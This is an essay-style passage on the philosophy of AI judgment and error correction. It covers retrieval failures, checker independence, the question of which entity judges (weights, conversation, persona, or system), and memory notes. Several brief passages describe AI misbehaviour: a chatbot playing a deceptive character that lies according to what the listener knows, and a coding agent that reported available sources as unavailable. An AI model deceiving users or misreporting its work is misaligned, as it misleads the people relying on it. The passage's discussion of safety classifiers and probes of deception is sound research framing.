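Retrieval can fail if the index is out of date, if the software finds a passage that resembles the question only in wording, or if it cuts a document in the wrong place. If it cuts "Sydney is the capital of New South Wales" after "capital", the model receives a fragment that supports the wrong answer about Australia's capital. Reynolds calls retrieval "decorative" when the search runs but returns nothing relevant to the question.

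Uptake can fail even when everything else works. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a separately calibrated monitor that correctly reports that the thermometer has drifted. If the people in charge ignore every alert, the system lacks corrective control, because nothing connects the alert to what the system does.

It is harder to tell whether a check is independent. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and two checkers each get 80 right. One resembles the model and repeats 16 of its mistakes, while the other's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, so it repeats only 4. The similar checker exposes 4 mistakes and objects to 4 right answers, and the unrelated one exposes 16 and objects to 16. If the model always defers to the checker, it ends up with the checker's answers, so its score stays at 80 in both cases. If someone instead settles each disagreement by looking up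 the facts, the score rises to 84 with the similar checker and 96 with the unrelated one. This is why Reynolds wants researchers to measure both how often a checker repeats errors and how often it objects to correct outputs.

Reynolds gives a small example from the preparation of his own paper. A coding agent reported that some sources were unavailable, and it used a local library of references only after he directed it there. He also discusses a coding agent from Anthropic in which a separate classifier examines each proposed action and blocks those it judges destructive, irreversible or outside the working environment. When the classifier is right, it prevents a mistake that the acting model hasn't noticed. But it checks for safety rather than truth, and Reynolds notes that nobody has measured whether giving the classifier more information about the software project made its errors less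 like the agent's.

He also proposes an experiment to test his account, though it has no results yet. He would give a medical system a search tool and a measuring tool, and ask it two kinds of question. He predicts that searching will help it answer questions about what a guideline recommends, and that measuring will help with questions about a particular patient's current condition. If searching helped equally with both, that would count against his distinction between routes. He admits that a simpler theory, on which systems do better when they have more relevant information, could predict the same pattern.

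Corrective control isn't enough for judgment. A thermostat that adjusts one thermometer whenever it disagrees with another has some corrective control over its readings, but it makes no judgments. Judgment doesn't require corrective control either. A hermit who believes that the old king is still alive may have no way to learn that he died last month, yet she has made a false judgment. Reynolds does, however, explain why some false outputs occur and what would prevent them. Hicks and his colleagues attribute such outputs to indifference to truth, but Reynolds replies that his own diagnosis "asks for a route, not a better attitude".

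### The weights or the conversation

If a system of several parts produces "Sydney" and later withdraws it, we still have to ask what, if anything, made a judgment. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to virtual entities tied to particular conversations, not to a model in the abstract or a piece of hardware. He credits these entities with "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether they have real beliefs.

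Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report his reasons for rejecting the model itself. A model, understood as the function that the weights define, is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to the next. These are serious problems for treating it as a judge in Frege's sense, because judging is an act and the weights do nothing until a computer runs them. The same weights may also be producing "Sydney" for one user and "Canberra" for another at the same moment. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because one chip can process many conversations at once and several data centres can share a single conversation.

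The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting participant in a conversation is an illusion too. One reply may be computed in Vancouver and the next in Virginia, and he holds that only the written record connects them. On this view, a model that withdraws the answer "Sydney" is like a doctor who reads a predecessor's notes and corrects the predecessor's mistaken diagnosis.

Beckmann and Butlin answer that the network carries more than text from one step to the next. For each token, it stores vectors that it can consult when it processes later ones. In one version of Meta's Llama 3, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on

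8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

such links, from 8 sets of stored vectors in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens. The number alone proves little, since a video player also passes on a great deal of data. A better reason is that some of the links carry plans. When Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a state for "rabbit" became active before the new line began and guided the words leading up to it.

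They also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had come to talk as if it were conscious. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. After they edited the stored vectors for the model's earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged, it called itself a language model all ten times. The experiment is preliminary, but it is direct evidence against the claim that only the text connects one step with the next.

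If another server with the same weights continues the conversation, it can rebuild nearly the same vectors from the text. A different model would have to build its own vectors, which might lead to a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models probably contains two minds in succession, while Chalmers prefers to count one thread. The disagreement affects correction because some products route questions between a standard model and a reasoning model. If the first outputs "Sydney" and the second outputs "I was wrong", the mistake was probably another mind's on Beckmann and Butlin's view, but the speaker's own on Chalmers's.

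### The character

Another candidate is the character that a chatbot portrays. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre (this is Laria Reynolds, not the Reynolds of the lead example). They imagine a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has to think of an object. It doesn't choose one at the start, but gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot may name different objects that all fit. In their view, it commits itself to a character no more firmly than to an object.

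They apply this to false statements. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may output that France are the champions. On their account, the model is playing a helpful person with the knowledge of 2018, who would believe this, but the model itself doesn't. They conclude that because a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", it can't literally assert a falsehood in good faith or set out to deceive anyone.

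Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of false output by how the model behaves. If it is making something up, regenerating the response should produce many different answers. If it has wrong information in its weights, it should keep giving the same one. If it is playing a deceptive character, it may also give one listener the same answer each time, but its answers will depend on what the listener knows. A dishonest car dealer, for example, would lie about a car's age only to a buyer who didn't know it. These tests are useful, but consistency doesn't show that anything takes the answer to be true, since an actor can deliver the same line every night without believing it.

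The comparison with actors also has a limit. An actor who plays a flat-earther has her own view of the earth's shape, so we can say the character is mistaken and she isn't. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the underlying model has any beliefs of its own, so there is no one who is pretending. They were writing mainly about pretrained models, and they allowed that further training might make the model harder to distinguish from the character. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan was still wary of attributing beliefs to simple chatbots, and described a chatbot's professed desire for self-preservation as "mere" role-play.

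Later experiments suggest that models take on some roles more fully than others. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and found a direction in their internal states that separates the usual helpful assistant from characters such as ghosts and demons. When Llama 3.3 70B was prompted to play an engineer and asked whether it was a language model, it said it was, but that it was also an engineer. When the researchers pushed its internal states away from the assistant along this direction, it denied being a language model. Only the first answer resembles an actor stepping out of character to answer a question.

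Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked at how the states themselves changed. They trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers in Google's Gemma 3. Telling the model that it was "opposite day" reversed the probe's readings, so they trained a second probe that still worked under that instruction. They then gave the model a conversation in which a chatbot came to claim that it was conscious. The second probe's readings reversed for questions on that subject but stayed roughly the same for general science questions, even though another model had written the conversation. A science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

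If the probe tracks what the model takes to be true, the same weights can support contrary judgments in different conversations. Lampinen and colleagues are more cautious, because the probe's readings may no longer mean the same thing after a long conversation. Beckmann and Butlin also cite other work in which models portrayed historical figures convincingly while their representations of truth stayed largely intact. So in at least some role-play, the model seems to speak in character without coming to believe what it says.

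Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the idea that when the persona changes within a conversation, one mind literally replaces another. They acknowledge the difficulty that a new persona has access to the states formed under the old one. It is awkward to say that it came into existence already able to recall "Sydney" as its own answer. The railway worker Phineas Gage likewise kept his memories after an iron rod damaged his brain, and we count him as one person even though he behaved so differently that friends said he was no longer Gage.

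Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the character more directly. They adopt a view associated with Daniel Dennett, on which something has beliefs if attributing them lets us predict its behaviour more efficiently than any simpler description would. They imagine Roberta and Callum playing a queen and a bard in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. We can predict what the queen will do from her supposed beliefs, but the players' minds alone explain the game better than the players' and characters' minds together, so the queen has no mind of her own. Keeling and Street argue that no such simpler explanation can replace the character in a conversation with a chatbot. On their account, the character's mind arises in the interaction between the user and the model, and several models can sustain it.

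They offer this as a plausible position for those who accept Dennett's view, which they don't defend. The position also has an odd consequence for correction. If the user helps to sustain the character, her objection to "Sydney" doesn't come entirely from outside it.

### The arrangement or the people

An arrangement of model, tools and reviewers can correct answers that the model alone would get wrong, but this doesn't show that the arrangement itself judges. Reynolds compares his idea with theories on which a notebook can be part of a person's mind, but says that an arrangement needn't be a thinker. A good reason not to treat it as one is that its parts depend on the question, since a search tool belongs to it for one answer and not for the next. A judge whose parts changed with every question would have trouble keeping any beliefs that a new judgment could contradict. And if the arrangement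 includes a doctor who reads and approves the answer, her judgment may be the only one we need to assume.

If a user reads the answer "Sydney" and believes it, the user has made a false judgment, whatever happened inside the model. But users' judgments can't account for every false output, because one program may send a wrong figure to another without any person seeing it. Attributing the statement to a company as its proxy doesn't help either, since the company may have no view about that figure. In such a case, either nobody made a judgment or something other than a person did.

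### One agent or two processes

Agolli's agent raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because it keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. If an engineer thinks a bridge is safe and an inspector thinks her reasons are inadequate, neither is in conflict with herself. Agolli accepts that a model that gives incompatible answers to two prompts may not be in conflict with itself either.

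Agolli thinks the adverse judgment, like the belief, has to play a part in the agent's continuing activity. It should affect how the agent reports the conclusion and whether it asks for a check. He thinks the interventions described earlier, which would alter each state without disturbing the other, would give the best behavioural evidence of two attitudes with separate grounds rather than one attitude inconsistently expressed. But psychologists use the same pattern to show that two abilities have separate mechanisms, and the engineer and the inspector would show it too. It would be more telling if the two states worked together, for instance if the agent's doubts led it to check the conclusion before building on it. Agolli's design advice doesn't depend on whether one agent has both states, since two processes that disagree need some way to settle the matter in either case.

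### Corrections that don't last

Because the weights stay fixed during ordinary use, a user's correction in a chat without stored memory has no effect after the conversation ends. Reynolds says such a system has corrective control only within one conversation.

If the weights were the judge, it would be hard to say that they had recognised an error, since nothing about them changed. If the judge is the conversation, the correction lasted as long as the judge did. But a correction doesn't have to last to be real. A woman with severe amnesia who looks at a calendar may recognise that she had the wrong year, even if she gives the wrong year again an hour later. We know that the same woman made the mistake twice because she has one body and one past, but two conversations that share only their weights might belong to one judge that forgets or to two separate judges.

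Stored notes can carry a correction into later sessions. Reynolds mentions the project memory in Anthropic's Claude Code, which can affect sessions that load it. A session that loads the note "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney" can avoid the old mistake without having made it. The note might work like the woman's diary, which reminds her of what she once found out, or like the notes that one doctor leaves for another. The effect on the answer would be the same either way, so we can't tell which it is from better answers in later sessions.
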